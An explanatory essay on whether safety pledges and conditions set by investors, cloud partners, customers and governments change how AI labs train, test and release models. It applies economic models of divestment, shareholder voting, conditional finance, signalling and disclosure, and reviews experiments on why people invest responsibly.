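# Do the Safety Commitments of Investors and Partners Change How AI Is Developed?

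## What investors and partners ask of AI companies, and what would count as change

A small number of companies, known in the field as AI labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Training a leading model takes more computing power than a young company can pay for from its own sales, so the labs depend on investors, cloud providers that rent them computers, business customers and governments. Many of these backers have said they want AI to be safe, meaning roughly that it should be unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Some have signed safety pledges or written safety conditions into contracts, and the labs have made their own promises.

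Do safety commitments change labs' development practice, meaning how they train, test, secure and release models, or do they mostly improve the reputation of whoever makes them? A commitment here is any public or contractual promise about conduct made by an investor, a partner or a lab. Direct evidence on AI labs is thin. Researchers have studied the same question for older kinds of corporate promises, mostly about pollution and carbon, and their work provides methods and some idea of what to expect.

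### Who has a hold on an AI lab

Venture capital funds are usually the first to invest. They buy shares in a young private company, often with a seat on its board, and they have the most leverage before they hand over the money. They can screen companies, which means applying a rule about which ones to fund, and they can sign public pledges, as a group of venture firms did in 2023.

Strategic investors buy a stake in a lab because they also want to do business with it. They now invest far more than ordinary venture capital firms do. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia. Amazon has also put around $8 billion into Anthropic since 2023, and Nolan (2026) reported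 in *Fortune* that this stake was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. The data firm PitchBook (2026) counts Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest revenue counterparties.

Stakes of this size bring few votes. Amazon holds its share of Anthropic as nonvoting preferred stock and convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Microsoft owns 27 per cent of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), the commentator M.G. Siegler suspects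 that the big technology companies avoid taking control because it would raise concerns.

A strategic investor can therefore influence a lab mainly through the contract. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic but paid only $10 billion upfront, and Nolan reports that the other $30 billion depends on milestones. A backer could in principle make a safety test one of those milestones, but it would have to be willing to enforce the test, and it depends on the lab too. A cloud provider that cuts off a lab loses a very large customer and immediately lowers the value of its own investment.

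Investors have two classic ways to influence a listed company, exit and voice. Exit means selling its shares or refusing to hold them. Voice means using ownership through votes, board seats, or private talks, which investors call engagement. Voice is less effective where founders keep control through dual-class shares, some of which carry many more votes than others. Anthropic's founders plan to hold just over half of the general vote.

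Customers can refuse to buy, or can ask for test results and security guarantees first. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and more than 1,000 of them were spending over $1 million a year by early April 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Business customers therefore have considerable power as a group, though most have little individually. Providers may also not respond fully to what these customers want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one AI provider selling to competing firms. In the model, competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider may spend too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its spending.

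Governments also buy AI, and they can back their requests for promises with the threat of law. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from a group of companies that eventually grew to 15. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups the commitments under three duties: to make products safe before release, to secure models and systems, and to earn public trust. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

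### What responsible investors already promise

Socially responsible investment (SRI) is investing that weighs social or environmental effects as well as financial return. Investors assess a company's non-financial conduct under three headings: environmental, social and governance (ESG). Commercial agencies sell ESG ratings, which score a company for its ESG conduct or for its exposure to ESG risk. These scores can differ, since a company can harm outsiders and still face little risk itself. Sustainable funds hold a record $4.2 trillion, according to a Morgan Stanley figure given in *Sustainable Funds Outperform, Hit Record AUM in H1 2026* (Segal, 2026). The largest public pledge by institutional investors is the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). A group of these investors drew up the principles at the invitation of Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, and launched them in 2006.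 The PRI has UN support but is not part of the UN. Signatories promise to build ESG issues into their analysis, to be active owners, to seek disclosure from companies, to promote the principles, to work together and to report on their progress.

The PRI calls its principles "voluntary and aspirational", and signatories commit to them only where they are consistent with their duty to clients. Investors can choose from a list of possible actions, which includes filing shareholder resolutions but also less demanding steps, such as mentioning ESG in a policy statement and recommending some staff training.

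Most signatories also give financial reasons for signing up. Across reports from 4,327 of them, 74 per cent of policies tied responsible investment to the duty to clients, and two thirds of the stated rationales for acting on sustainability outcomes rested on financial materiality, that is, on effects on investment value (Sustainable Investor's *AUM in Action* has the figures). How much safety would an investor of this kind ask for? Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, offer a simple formula for what a risky investment is worth to someone who dislikes risk:

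RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Risk-adjusted value (RAV) is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ is the strength of the investor's dislike of uncertainty. If λ is 0.5, a stake with an expected return of 100 and a spread of 40 is worth 80. A safety measure that costs 5 and halves the spread raises the value to 85, so the investor should demand it. A measure that costs 5 and protects only third parties lowers the value to 75. In a boom, when investors worry less about risk and λ falls to 0.1, even the first measure lowers the value, from 96 to 93. Tomei and colleagues note that E(X) leaves out harm to others unless someone includes it, and that λ tends to be low in periods of AI hype.

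### Two readings of a promise

Commitments may change practice because labs need what their backers supply, and a backer who cares can attach conditions. A public promise also gives employees and journalists something to hold the lab to. Psychologists have found that hard but attainable goals focus attention and effort, and *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) describes how a distant target could in this way lead to nearer and firmer obligations. Commercial pressure has changed what companies do in other industries. Tomei and colleagues describe commercial landlords in disaster-prone areas who responded to rising insurance premiums by, among other things, installing new roofs. But those landlords were responding to higher premiums, and a pledge has no financial consequences unless someone adds them.

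The rival reading is that commitments mainly signal virtue. Symbolic responsibility wins a company approval without a matching change in conduct, and researchers call a lasting gap between stated policy and practice decoupling. The rules of most pledges make this easy. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) observed that most of the hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements in Europe and the United States had no explicit means of punishing companies that cooperated only symbolically, and that some could not even identify them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues similarly that without credible outside audits, a careful AI developer bears the higher cost of safety while a careless one can make much the same claims for less.

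These readings conflict less than they seem to, because a lab's motive for signing and the effect of its promise need separate evidence. A lab may sign for its reputation and later find that the promise binds it. It may also be sincere and still do nothing for years because it is waiting to learn which measures work, a possibility Dietz and Hastreiter raise for climate targets.

### A ladder of change

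"Change" can mean anything from a press release to a safer product, so assessing it requires a clear standard. *Symbolic or Substantive Action* (2026), a systematic review of research on corporate climate pledges, found that studies defined "symbolic" and "substantive" inconsistently. It sorts the definitions into three frames: intent (the motivation for acting), effort (the depth of operational changes), and results (improvements in environmental performance). Two studies can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same pledge because one looked at budgets and the other at emissions.

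For AI labs it helps to cut more finely, into five rungs.

| Rung | What it looks like at an AI lab | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A statement | The lab or its investor announces support for safe AI | Intent, as declared |
| 2. A written policy | The lab publishes a safety framework, setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Intent, with a little effort |
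| 3. Staff and money | The lab gives people, budget and computing power to testing and security | Effort |
| 4. A decision that cost something | The lab delays a release or stops a training run | Effort, and good evidence of intent |
| 5. A measured outcome | The lab's models are harder to misuse, or cause fewer accidents, than they otherwise would be | Results |

The line between symbolic and substantive action falls somewhere around the third rung, based on a 1992 definition by Mahon and Waddock. *Symbolic responses* reproduces their definition, in which symbolic action is meant to frame an issue, while substantive action takes identifiable steps to deal with it and often requires money, equipment and staff. But spending on safety research is an ambiguous sign of substance, because the research can have other benefits for a lab. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney,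 Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest share, 39 per cent, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, a technique that began as a safety measure and also makes chatbots more helpful. A lab with no interest in safety would have paid for some of that work. The count also excludes research the labs didn't publish.

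The fourth rung matters so much because a lab that delays a release loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. A lab that cared only about appearances would avoid a delay unless the product was not ready anyway. The fifth rung is what everyone ultimately wants, but it is the hardest to observe, because we can infer little from the absence of a catastrophe that was improbable in any given year.

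How a researcher scores the rungs can decide the finding. Dietz and Hastreiter studied companies that pledged to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by around mid-century; in their sample of roughly 2,000 large companies, the number with such pledges rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. They measured climate management with 13 indicators, from disclosing emissions to setting an internal carbon price. A plain count of the indicators showed no significant change after a pledge. They then gave each indicator a weight according to its rarity:

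w = log((N + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here N is the number of companies and n is the number that satisfy the indicator. With 1,000 companies, a practice that 100 of them follow counts about 22 times as much as one that 900 follow. On this weighted score, the pledging companies improved in the two years after the pledge, mostly in strategic planning. In the matched comparison, emissions showed no statistically significant fall, though the estimates leaned downwards, so it remains unclear whether pledging reduces emissions.

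### Selection and influence

Suppose a fund that has signed a safety pledge owns ten AI companies, and an outside body scores every company's safety practice out of 100. The fund's ten companies average 70, while ten similar companies it does not own average 50. In its brochure, the fund credits its stewardship for the 20-point gap.

When the fund invested two years ago, its ten companies already averaged 60 and the other ten averaged 40. The whole gap existed at the start, so it reflects selection (the fund picked better companies) rather than influence (the fund improved them). Both groups have since risen by 10 points, and subtracting one rise from the other gives an estimated influence of zero. If the other companies had gained only 3 points, the estimate would be 7. Researchers call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same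 amount if the fund had not invested.

CSP, a research centre at the University of Zurich, calls the effect an investment has on the status quo "additionality" and warns that existing tools for measuring impact tend to omit it. *Can Sustainable Investing Save the World?* (Kölbel, Heeb and colleagues, 2020) applies the same condition by defining investor impact as the change that investors trigger in companies, so owning a responsible company does not qualify.

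Dietz and Hastreiter found evidence of selection in net zero pledges. Companies with better climate management were more likely to make a pledge in the following year, and some of the improvement on the weighted score began before the announcement. They therefore matched companies that pledged with similar ones that had not yet done so. They also found that companies without pledges were catching up on the basic practices, so a before-and-after comparison of the pledging companies alone would have credited the pledge with progress that other companies were making too. But if the early pledges shamed other companies into improving, the comparison group also reflects some of the pledges' influence, and the estimate is too low.

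A change in a lab's conduct after a pledge is weak evidence that the pledge caused it, and the problem is worse in AI. A lab's safety team may double in the year after it signs because the whole company doubled. Its models may get more testing because they have become more dangerous, or because a new law is coming. There is also almost no comparison group, since there are only a few leading labs and, once 15 companies have signed the same White House commitments, hardly any comparable company is left outside. Without a control group, the most persuasive evidence is a dated record showing that a lab planned one thing, a backer with real leverage objected, and the lab then did something else to its own disadvantage.

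## What economic theory predicts

Records of that kind are rare, so it helps to know when theory predicts that a backer's wishes will change a company's conduct. Economists have studied this for polluting companies, using models in which a firm chooses between a cheap, dirty production method and a cleaner, more expensive one. A lab deciding whether to test an AI model for three more months faces a similar choice. The comparison isn't perfect, because a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

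### Exit and the cost of capital

Selling a company's shares takes no money out of the company, since the buyer pays the seller. But it can raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return investors require to fund it. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models how this happens. When green investors refuse to hold a polluter's shares, the remaining investors must each hold more of them and bear more of the risk, which they will do only at a lower price. The polluter then raises less money from each new share, and it reforms if this loss exceeds the cost of cleaning up. In the model, with realistic figures, green investors would need to control more than 20 per cent of funds before any polluter reformed. They controlled at most 10 per cent at the time.

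Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, are more pessimistic. They derive a formula for the size of the effect, which Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) set out in full in an earlier presentation:

Extra cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²) × (σ_D/σ)²

The left side is how much more return shunned companies must offer than other companies because some investors avoid them. MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, historically about 6 per cent a year. V is the shunned companies' share of the stock market's value, and γ is the share of all investors' wealth that belongs to people who shun them. ρ is the correlation between the returns of shunned and other companies. If ρ is 1, the two are perfect substitutes and shunned companies don't have to offer any extra return. The last term compares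 the volatility of the shunned shares, σ_D, with that of the whole market, σ.

For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen put V at 27 per cent, γ at 2 per cent and ρ at 0.93, with equal volatilities. These values give an extra cost of 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If γ is 33 per cent, about the industry's highest estimate, the extra cost is still only 10.6 basis points. They conclude that responsible investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. Heinkel and colleagues' threshold is much lower, at 20 per cent, partly because they asked when the first polluter would reform.

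An AI lab differs from an average polluter in ways that raise the figure. Suppose that a careless lab makes up 2 per cent of the stock market, that investors with 10 per cent of all wealth refuse to hold its shares, that the shares are twice as volatile as the market, and that ρ is only 0.6. The extra cost is then 6% × 0.02 × (0.1/0.9) × 0.64 × 4, or about 3.4 basis points. Anthropic raised $81.31 billion when it priced its initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). On that sum, 3.4 basis points is about $28 million a year, and a lab is unlikely to delay a major release to save that much.

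The loss to existing owners is larger. A share's price falls by roughly the rise in the required return multiplied by the share's duration, which is the average wait, in years, for its payouts. With a duration of 20 years, the imaginary lab's shares would fall by about 0.7 per cent. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's approximate value at the IPO, that is about $10 billion. Owners should be willing to pay for a good deal of safety testing to avoid such a loss, but they would have trouble noticing it, because shares this volatile often move by more than that in a day.

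The formula also assumes that the price adjusts until demand matches supply. But in an oversubscribed round, investors ask for more shares than the company is selling at that price, so when a principled investor declines, the next in the queue takes the shares. *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026) warns that such orders are nonbinding and padded. Even if only half of Anthropic's orders were genuine, though, investors behind about two thirds of the genuine orders would have had to refuse before any of the $81 billion of stock went unsold. Fewer orders might still have lowered the price, since Anthropic priced the shares above its target range.

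Exit should therefore matter most to companies that need capital and have few other sources of it. Some evidence supports this. Berle, He and Odegaard (2022) found that exclusion by a large fund cost companies little, but that those with fast-growing revenue, and so more need for investment, were more likely to get the exclusion revoked.

### When votes beat selling

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting. In their model a firm does harm h to the world unless it spends d on cleaning up. Each shareholder puts some weight w, between 0 and 1, on the welfare of everyone else. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of the firm votes for the clean-up if

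w × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

The right side is the shareholder's own loss. The bracket on the left is the benefit to the world minus the loss to the other shareholders. The right side is close to zero for someone with a tiny holding, so any positive w is enough as long as h exceeds d. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, a binding vote gives the socially best result. The vote also prevents free riding, because everyone pays for the clean-up once the majority has chosen it.

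They illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance. The substance ended up in the Ohio River instead and did about $350 million of harm. Incineration would have cost the Bronfman family, which owned about 20 per cent of DuPont, $3.8 million, and the net gain to others would have been about $335 million. The family would therefore have favoured it only if w, the weight they gave to other people's gains, was above roughly 0.01. An investor with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family was involved in the decision.

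Exit requires far more altruism. Shareholders who sell personally give up profit, while less scrupulous buyers limit the fall in the share price. With DuPont's numbers, nobody divests unless some investors have a w of at least about 0.04, and some firms stay dirty unless every investor has a w that high. Divestors also have trouble committing to avoid dirty firms, because once their threat has persuaded a firm to become clean, they can make more money by switching back to the dirty ones.

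Exit works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, because voting then achieves nothing. A divestment campaign can also keep an issue in the news each time a famous institution joins, an effect that Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. But they show that exit can push firms into a clean-up that costs more than the harm it prevents.

Most shareholders in AI labs can't hold the binding vote that the model assumes. Founders who expect activism can protect themselves with dual-class shares, and where founders control the vote, as at Anthropic, the outcome depends mainly on w, the weight they place on other people's welfare. Suppose a lab's founders own 10 per cent of its shares but control the vote, and a safety measure would cost the company $10 billion and spare outsiders $30 billion of expected harm. The founders lose $1 billion and the rest of the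 world gains $21 billion, so they approve the measure if w is above about 0.05. This requires only modest altruism, but small shareholders would have needed almost none.

Founder control also has a safety benefit, because a founder with a majority of the votes can block a harmful takeover. Broccardo and colleagues describe how a selfish bidder can buy a company whose shareholders have made it clean, switch it back to the dirty method and keep the profit. Small shareholders sell even if they dislike the plan, because each assumes that one refusal won't stop it. The larger difficulty in applying the model to AI is that it assumes the harm, h, is common knowledge. Investors disagree widely about how dangerous a given AI system is, and the lab knows more than they do.

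### Paying for the safer choice

Backers without votes can still attach conditions to their money. In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) ask what a responsible fund must do to change a firm's choice when many other investors will finance the dirty option. The answer depends on the fund's mandate. A fund with a narrow mandate counts only the harm done by companies it owns. It can meet that mandate by buying companies that would have been clean anyway, without lowering its returns or changing what any company does. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath and colleagues report a similar pattern in real funds.

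Under what Oehmke and Opp call an impact mandate, a fund counts the harm that would occur if it did not invest. Such a fund can change the firm's choice, but it must accept a financial loss. For example, a lab might expect to earn $10 billion from a quick release and $9 billion from a slower, better-tested one that avoids $4 billion of harm to others. Profit-seeking investors will fund the quick release, so someone has to make up the $1 billion difference for the lab to choose the slower one. The fund might pay $5 billion for shares worth $4 billion, on condition that the lab chooses the slower release. The deal is worthwhile for the fund if it values each dollar of avoided harm at more than 25 cents.

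The condition has to be enforceable. Oehmke and Opp describe two ways to enforce it. Investors can buy a bond with a covenant, a clause that binds the firm to the clean method, or a special class of shares that controls the choice of method. Large investors in AI labs have tended to buy shares without ordinary votes instead of shares with this kind of control, but they could still use a covenant.

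In this model, a responsible fund that earns at least the market return for the risk it takes isn't changing what companies do. Oehmke and Opp derive this result by assuming that profit-seeking capital is unlimited. In practice, a fund that spots an overlooked safety problem might do good and make money. Still, the result is a reason for suspicion when an investor advertises both full returns and large effects on companies' conduct.

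In the lab example, a fund that plans to lose some money would attract a purely self-interested investor only if that investor would otherwise personally suffer at least a quarter of the harm avoided. Nobody suffers that much from a risk spread over the whole world, so everyone waits for someone else to pay. Investors who get a "warm glow" from contributing can partly solve this problem, as can state-owned funds that invest for all their citizens.

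Money spent this way does the most good at a company that is close to making the safer choice on its own. Oehmke and Opp rank investments by the benefit each dollar buys under the fund's mandate. Companies whose founders care more about harm rank higher because they need less persuading, but once the founders care enough to make the safe choice unaided, the benefit drops to zero. A safety-minded investor who backs the most safety-minded lab may therefore be paying for choices the lab would have made anyway.

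### When a pledge is worth believing

Even a pledge that changes nothing at the lab that signs it could tell investors which labs are careful. For this it has to be a costly signal, an act that shows a trait because it would be too expensive for those who lack the trait. Let B be the benefit to a lab if others believe it is careful, such as cheaper capital or more business customers. A pledge separates careful labs from careless ones only if

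cost to a careful lab < B < cost to a careless lab

Suppose the benefit of signing, B, is $500 million, and the pledge lets outside inspectors block any release that fails their tests. Signing costs a careful lab $200 million, because it already does most of the required work, but would cost a careless lab $800 million in repeated delays. The careful lab therefore gains $300 million by signing, while the careless lab would lose $300 million. Only the careful lab signs, so investors can trust the signature as evidence that a lab is careful.

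If the labs are asked only for a general statement of support for safety, with no inspectors, signing costs the careful lab $10 million and the careless lab $40 million, so both sign. Investors can no longer tell them apart and pay for the average. If half of all labs are careful, a signature is worth $250 million and the careful lab ends up with $240 million. That is less than it would get under the strict pledge, so it has a reason to want tougher rules. But if more than about 62 per cent of labs are careful, the average is high enough that the careful lab does better with the general statement. In an industry with a good reputation, the most careful labs may therefore have little interest in strict pledges.

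Most real pledges have no inspectors, so the expected cost to a careless lab of signing and cheating is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If exposure would cost the lab $2 billion and the chance is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $100 million and cheating pays. The chance has to exceed 25 per cent before the pledge again distinguishes careful labs from careless ones. This is why outside audits matter, as do penalties large enough to make up for unreliable detection.

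Even a signal that perfectly separates careful labs from careless ones won't make a careless lab reform unless the reward exceeds the combined cost of reform and the pledge. If becoming careful would cost the lab $400 million and the strict pledge another $200 million, it would reform for a reward of $700 million but not for $500 million. Responsible investors who want to use pledges to change conduct must therefore offer more than they would need to identify the labs that are already careful.

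### Could disclosure move enough money?

Tomei and colleagues propose giving markets better information by having labs publish standard figures, such as how much computing power they spend on safety work each quarter and the results of adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Insurers could use these figures to set premiums, large customers to choose suppliers, and investors to decide whom to fund. Labs with lower risk would get better terms, and rivals would copy them. Standard figures should also make it harder to get away with "safety washing", the AI equivalent of greenwashing.

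The argument is strongest where a lab's accidents would cost its investors money. Tomei and colleagues cite the oil company BP, whose Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010 led to $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs and cut its market value by $105 billion. Investors then pushed BP to disclose more about its risks. However, they did so after the spill had cost them money, and the courts and regulators who made BP pay deserve much of the credit. A danger that harms only outsiders gives investors far less reason to act, however fully the lab discloses it.

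Better information could even send more money to risky labs. In their formula for the value of a risky investment, Tomei and colleagues let the investor's dislike of uncertainty, λ, depend on how much the lab is hiding:

λ(I) = λ₀ × e^(s × I)

I measures how much less investors know than the lab, λ₀ is their dislike of uncertainty when they know everything, and s determines whether secrecy raises or lowers that dislike, and how strongly. Take an investment with an expected return of 100 and a spread of 40, with λ₀ at 0.5 and I at 1. If secrecy makes investors nervous (s = 0.5), their dislike of uncertainty, λ, rises to 0.82 and they value the stake at 67. Full disclosure raises the value to 80, and the lab attracts more money. If secrecy makes them overconfident (s = −0.5), λ falls to 0.30 and they value the stake at 88, so full disclosure lowers the value to 80. Overconfidence is more likely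 during AI hype, so disclosure would restrain investment and labs would have a financial reason to resist it.

Tomei and colleagues count about $33 trillion in investment capital: $5 trillion in hedge funds, $5 trillion in private equity, $11 trillion in sovereign wealth funds and $12 trillion in US pension funds. This total probably counts some money twice, because pension funds invest through private equity firms. To illustrate how much could move, they take 1 per cent of the total, or $330 billion, which is an assumption rather than a forecast. They compare this with the $46 million that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2023, though they concede that the two sums are not comparable. The comparison is misleading because a grant pays for research, whereas an investor who moves money into safer labs buys shares and expects the money back with a profit.

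The $330 billion seems likely to put less pressure on labs than its size suggests. If investors with 1 per cent of all investors' wealth shunned the imaginary lab described earlier, Berk and van Binsbergen's formula would give an extra cost of about 0.3 basis points. The Anthropic IPO offers a cruder check. If the whole $330 billion had been in the order book and then withdrawn, about $170 billion of orders would have remained for $81 billion of stock, though padded orders make the true margin uncertain. But a single investor with $330 billion, about four times what Anthropic raised, could put strong pressure on labs by offering them the money on condition that they adopt specific safety measures. The amount of capital matters less than whether its owners act together and attach terms.

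### What dependence does to a careful lab

A lab's need for outside money gives its backers influence, but it may also make a careful lab less careful. Oehmke and Opp's model contains a small version of this problem. For example, a founder who dislikes causing harm might have $10 million, enough to produce 8 units carefully or 10 carelessly. Each careful unit earns $250,000. Each careless unit earns $500,000, but the founder counts the harm it causes as a $350,000 loss, leaving $150,000. Working alone, the founder chooses the careful method because it is worth $2 million to them, compared with $1.5 million for the careless method.

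Outside investors will lend more against the more profitable plan. If, for example, they would finance an expansion to 100 careless units or 29 careful ones, the careless plan is now worth $15 million to the founder and the careful one about $7 million. The founder switches to the careless plan with the same values as before, and Oehmke and Opp describe such a founder as "corrupted" by financial markets.

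Some critics of the AI industry think every leading lab is in this position. They argue that a lab has to stay at the frontier to influence how AI develops, so it needs its backers' money and computing power. A backer that suspects the lab might shelve a finished model for the public good can fund a rival instead. The lab must therefore act as though profit came first, whatever its founders believe, and its safety policies will last only until they become expensive. These critics point to November 2023, when Microsoft's support helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive days after the board dismissed him.

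Broccardo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for new firms, and write that "competition drives out good behavior". Founders with no money of their own can't finance a company that plans to earn less than its rivals. But in their model, a firm that has already paid its start-up costs earns more than it needs to survive, so it can afford to be clean. A lab with several times more orders than shares to sell has some similar freedom, because it could accept a lower share price and still raise what it needs. It is hard to say how much, since many of those investors want shares because they expect the lab to maximise profit, and a long pause might drive them away. The lab has less freedom with its suppliers of computing power than with its investors, because few companies can supply computing power on the necessary scale.

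Safety can also be profitable, since customers pay for reliable products. Safety and profit conflict most over measures that protect only third parties or that let a rival release first. A lab with many willing backers is freer to keep an expensive promise, but equally free to ignore a backer who asks for one. A lab that depends on one or two backers would be expected to do what they want, which could include safety if they wanted it enough to pay for it.

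### Conditions for real change

The models' predictions are specific enough for evidence to contradict them. Each can be tested by looking for changes in a lab's practice that the lab would not have made otherwise.

| Route | When theory predicts real change | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Investors with a large share of available capital stay away, others cannot easily replace them, and they would return if the lab improved | A noticeably higher cost of funding, followed by a change that wins investors back |
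| Voice | People who care at least a little about harm to others hold most of the votes, and the result binds managers | Votes that pass, or private demands that managers meet at some cost |
| Conditional finance | The backer accepts a lower return, the terms name a practice, and the lab cannot get equally good money without them | Written terms, a price concession, and enforcement when the lab falls short |
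| Pledges | Signing and cheating costs more than a good reputation is worth, and the reward for signing also covers the cost of reform | Some labs refuse to sign, and signatories that break the pledge suffer for it |
| Disclosure | Outsiders can check and compare the figures, and the risks they reveal would cost investors or customers money | Funding, premiums or sales that shift after publication |
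| The lab's own promises | The lab has enough spare capital and computing power to survive the cost, or its main backers want the promise kept | Promises that survive when a rival is ahead or money is short |

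## Experiments on why people invest responsibly

Some of these models assume that responsible investors care about consequences, and so would give up more profit for a larger improvement. But people might also buy a responsible fund because it makes them feel good, because they dislike owning harmful companies, or because they want others to think well of them. Any of these motives can lead to the same purchase, so sales figures don't show why people bought the fund.

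An experiment can separate these motives by changing one feature of an investment at a time. For example, two funds might have the same label and the same expected return, but one prevents ten times as much pollution as the other. An investor who wants impact should pay much more for that fund, while one who wants what economists call "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself, has no reason to. Each motive also implies a different kind of demand for a fund that promises "safe AI".

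| Motive | What should raise the price people will pay | What they would want from a "safe AI" fund |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | A bigger change that happens only because they invest | Evidence that its money makes labs do safety work they would otherwise skip |
| Value alignment: owning companies that share one's values | Better conduct by the company, whoever caused it | Shares in labs that are already careful |
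| Warm glow | Anything that makes the choice feel better | A reassuring label |
| Social image | An audience | Something to tell other people about, for which a small holding is enough |

### Ten times the impact for the same price

Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2022), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, ran this kind of test with members of a Dutch association that protects investors' interests. Each investor chose between two funds with identical past returns and risk ratings, only one of which benefited the climate. That fund came with a stated cut in carbon dioxide emissions, which the researchers delivered by paying for verified carbon reduction projects. The cut was 0.5 tons per €1,000 invested for 97 investors and 5 tons for 99 others. Each investor made seven choices at varying fees, which showed how much extra they would pay for the green fund. The researchers then invested a real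 €1,000 for ten randomly selected participants and drew the fee at random, so nobody could gain by misstating the most they would pay.

On average, investors would pay €42.49 for the 0.5-ton cut and €48.78 for the 5-ton cut, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate question, they guessed that saving a ton of carbon dioxide costs about €99. At that price, the smaller cut would cost about €49 and the larger one about €490, so they offered close to their own estimate for the smaller cut and about a tenth of it for the larger.

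The investors had read the numbers correctly. Afterwards 95 per cent could state the exact cut in emissions, and those offered 5 tons rated their fund as a more meaningful contribution. The method could also detect differences in what investors would pay. When Heeb and colleagues varied past returns instead of emissions, investors would pay €12.82 for a fund that had beaten its rival by half a percentage point a year, and €121.22 for one that had beaten it by five points.

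Experienced investors also offered about the same amount for both cuts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 118 dedicated impact investors, whose median household wealth was between €1 million and €10 million, the investors offered €48.38 for the smaller cut and €49.64 for the larger one.

Investors responded slightly more to the size of the cut when they saw both green funds side by side, offering €31.09 for 0.5 tons and €40.07 for 5 tons. But when the researchers divided both cuts by ten, a new group offered almost the same amounts, €28.01 and €36.89. A cut of 0.5 tons was therefore worth about €31 to investors as the weaker green option and €37 as the stronger one. They seem to have paid mostly for a fund's rank among the funds they were shown. Heeb and colleagues warn that this gives asset managers a reason to design products for warm glow instead of impact. An asset manager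 could exploit the same habit by showing a "safe AI" fund next to funds that do nothing about safety.

The evidence that warm glow explains these results is weaker than the evidence of insensitivity. Investors said choosing the green fund felt good, and the size of the cut did not affect how good it felt. Those with stronger feelings also paid more per ton, while investors' estimates of the cost of saving a ton did not predict how much they paid. But people who care more about the climate may both feel better and pay more, so the feeling need not be the cause.

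### What a label adds

A newer experiment varied the label and the impact separately. Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eller and colleagues (2026), in *Financing Climate Protection*, offered German private investors similar choices, and 1,219 people completed the study. Some read about the emission cut in plain text, while others saw a score of up to five green leaves, under either a strict standard or a loose one. The strict standard gave three leaves to a fund that saved 5 tons and one leaf to a fund that saved 0.5 tons, while the loose standard gave them five and three.

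A tenfold increase in impact raised willingness to pay by about 20 per cent on average. Extra leaves raised willingness to pay even when the impact stayed the same, and investors said that a fund with more leaves felt better to choose. But when the number of leaves was the same and the impact was ten times larger, investors still paid more, typically by around €5. "Limited sensitivity" to impact is therefore a fairer summary than "no sensitivity".

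Investors were more willing to pay extra for greater impact when the label's standard was strict. Under the strict standard, 21 per cent would pay more than twice as much for ten times the impact, compared with 14 per cent of those who read plain text and 9 per cent under the loose standard. If AI funds work the same way, a lenient safety label would attract money but reduce the financial reward for doing more on safety.

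Investors may also misjudge how much good a fund does. *Beliefs about the climate impact of green investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) compares private investors' beliefs with those of academic experts. In the latest version, *Beliefs about the Climate Impact* (2026), the median private investor expected a €10,000 green investment to offset 10 per cent of an average person's carbon footprint. The experts' median was 2 per cent, and their most common answer was zero. Private investors who learned of the experts' answers lowered their own estimates and were willing to pay less for the green fund.

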